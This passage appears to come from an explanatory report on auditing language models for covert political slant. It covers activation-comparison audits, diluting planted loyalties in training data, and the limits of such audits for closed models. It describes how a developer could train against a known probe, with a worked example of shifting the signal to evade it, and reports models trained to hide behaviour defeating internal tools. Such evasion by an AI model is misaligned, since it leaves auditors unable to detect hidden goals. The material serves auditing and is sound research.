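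A political version would compare how easily a model learns left-leaning and right-leaning answers. It would need several ordinary models for comparison, because the economics training described earlier moved Gemma 3 12B about twice as far to the left as to the right. An auditor who tested only Gemma might mistake this difference for evidence of covert tuning.

### Whether a real slant would be harder to find

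Planted behaviours are probably easier to find than real ones, especially by comparing activations. The constant shift δ seems to come from overfitting. Every training example is about the same subject, so the model can lower its training error by representing that subject all the time. When Minder and colleagues replaced the component along δ with the original model's value, the tuned model got worse at predicting its training text. Two of the three models they tested also got better at predicting ordinary text.

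Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the trace. Even one ordinary text for every ten training texts made a large difference, and with equal amounts, no agent's average grade was higher than the grade for naming the broad topic. The mixing also weakened the implanted facts, especially in a small Llama model. Ordinary chat tuning, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

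A developer could benefit from this without being cunning, because companies already train chat models on broad mixtures of data. A few thousand slanted answers about taxes and policing could go into the same mixture as recipes and code. Lamerton and Roger diluted their examples in this way to about 3 per cent of the training data, and the loyalty still appeared in more than half of the conversations meant to trigger it.

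None of these audits used a model trained to lean left or right in general. The scepticism about AI regulation covers a single issue, and the loyalties concern a country and a politician. The copies of Gemma trained on left- and right-leaning economics answers would make a better test, because their slant spread to other subjects. Auditors could try to sort the copies without knowing which was which, with and without access to the activations. Including unmodified models would let them measure the rate of false alarms.

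### Closed weights, slanted references and evasion

Outsiders can't use these methods on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, whose weights are closed. Tam needed sustained time on a supercomputer even for an open model with eight billion parameters. The method of Kane and colleagues might work on closed models, since some companies already let customers train a model further without seeing its weights. These services would have to be modified to let an auditor restrict which weights change.

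An auditor with access to a model's weights would also have to check that the deployed model uses those same weights. Even compressing them can change a model's behaviour, as it did with a version of Perplexity's uncensored model. A company could also add an ideological slant through hidden instructions or a filter, which studying the weights would not reveal.

Comparison methods also fail if the base model is already slanted. Comparing it with the tuned version shows only what tuning added, so a developer who had filtered the pre-training data to favour one side would pass the audit. OLMo 3 leaned the same way at every stage that Ceron and colleagues examined, so its main lean wouldn't show up as something new. The auditor could use another company's model as the reference, as in the crosscoder comparison of Qwen and Llama. But two companies' models differ for many reasons, and a feature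 found in only one needn't be the result of a deliberate policy.

A developer who knew which probe the auditor would use could also train against it. Suppose the auditor's direction is d = (1, 0) and a slanted model's activation on a tax question is (2, 0), for a score of 2. The developer adds a training penalty that grows with the square of the score. Training can remove the penalty by moving the information to the second number, giving (0, 2). The score is now zero, but the answer is as slanted as before if later layers use the second number instead. The auditor's best defence is to fit a new probe to the finished model, using texts the developer hasn't seen.

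The AuditBench results suggest that a model might evade detection without being trained against a known probe. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models only to avoid confessing in words, but the harsher version of that training made internal tools useless on average.

An auditor cannot tell from activations whether a company intended a model's political lean, because a planned lean and one that came unnoticed from the company's example answers could look identical inside the model. The training data are better evidence. Lamerton and Roger found that a language model could pick out slanted examples in the data even when they were rare, though it made more mistakes as they became rarer. This check requires the company to give the auditor all of its training data, including the part it would most want to withhold.
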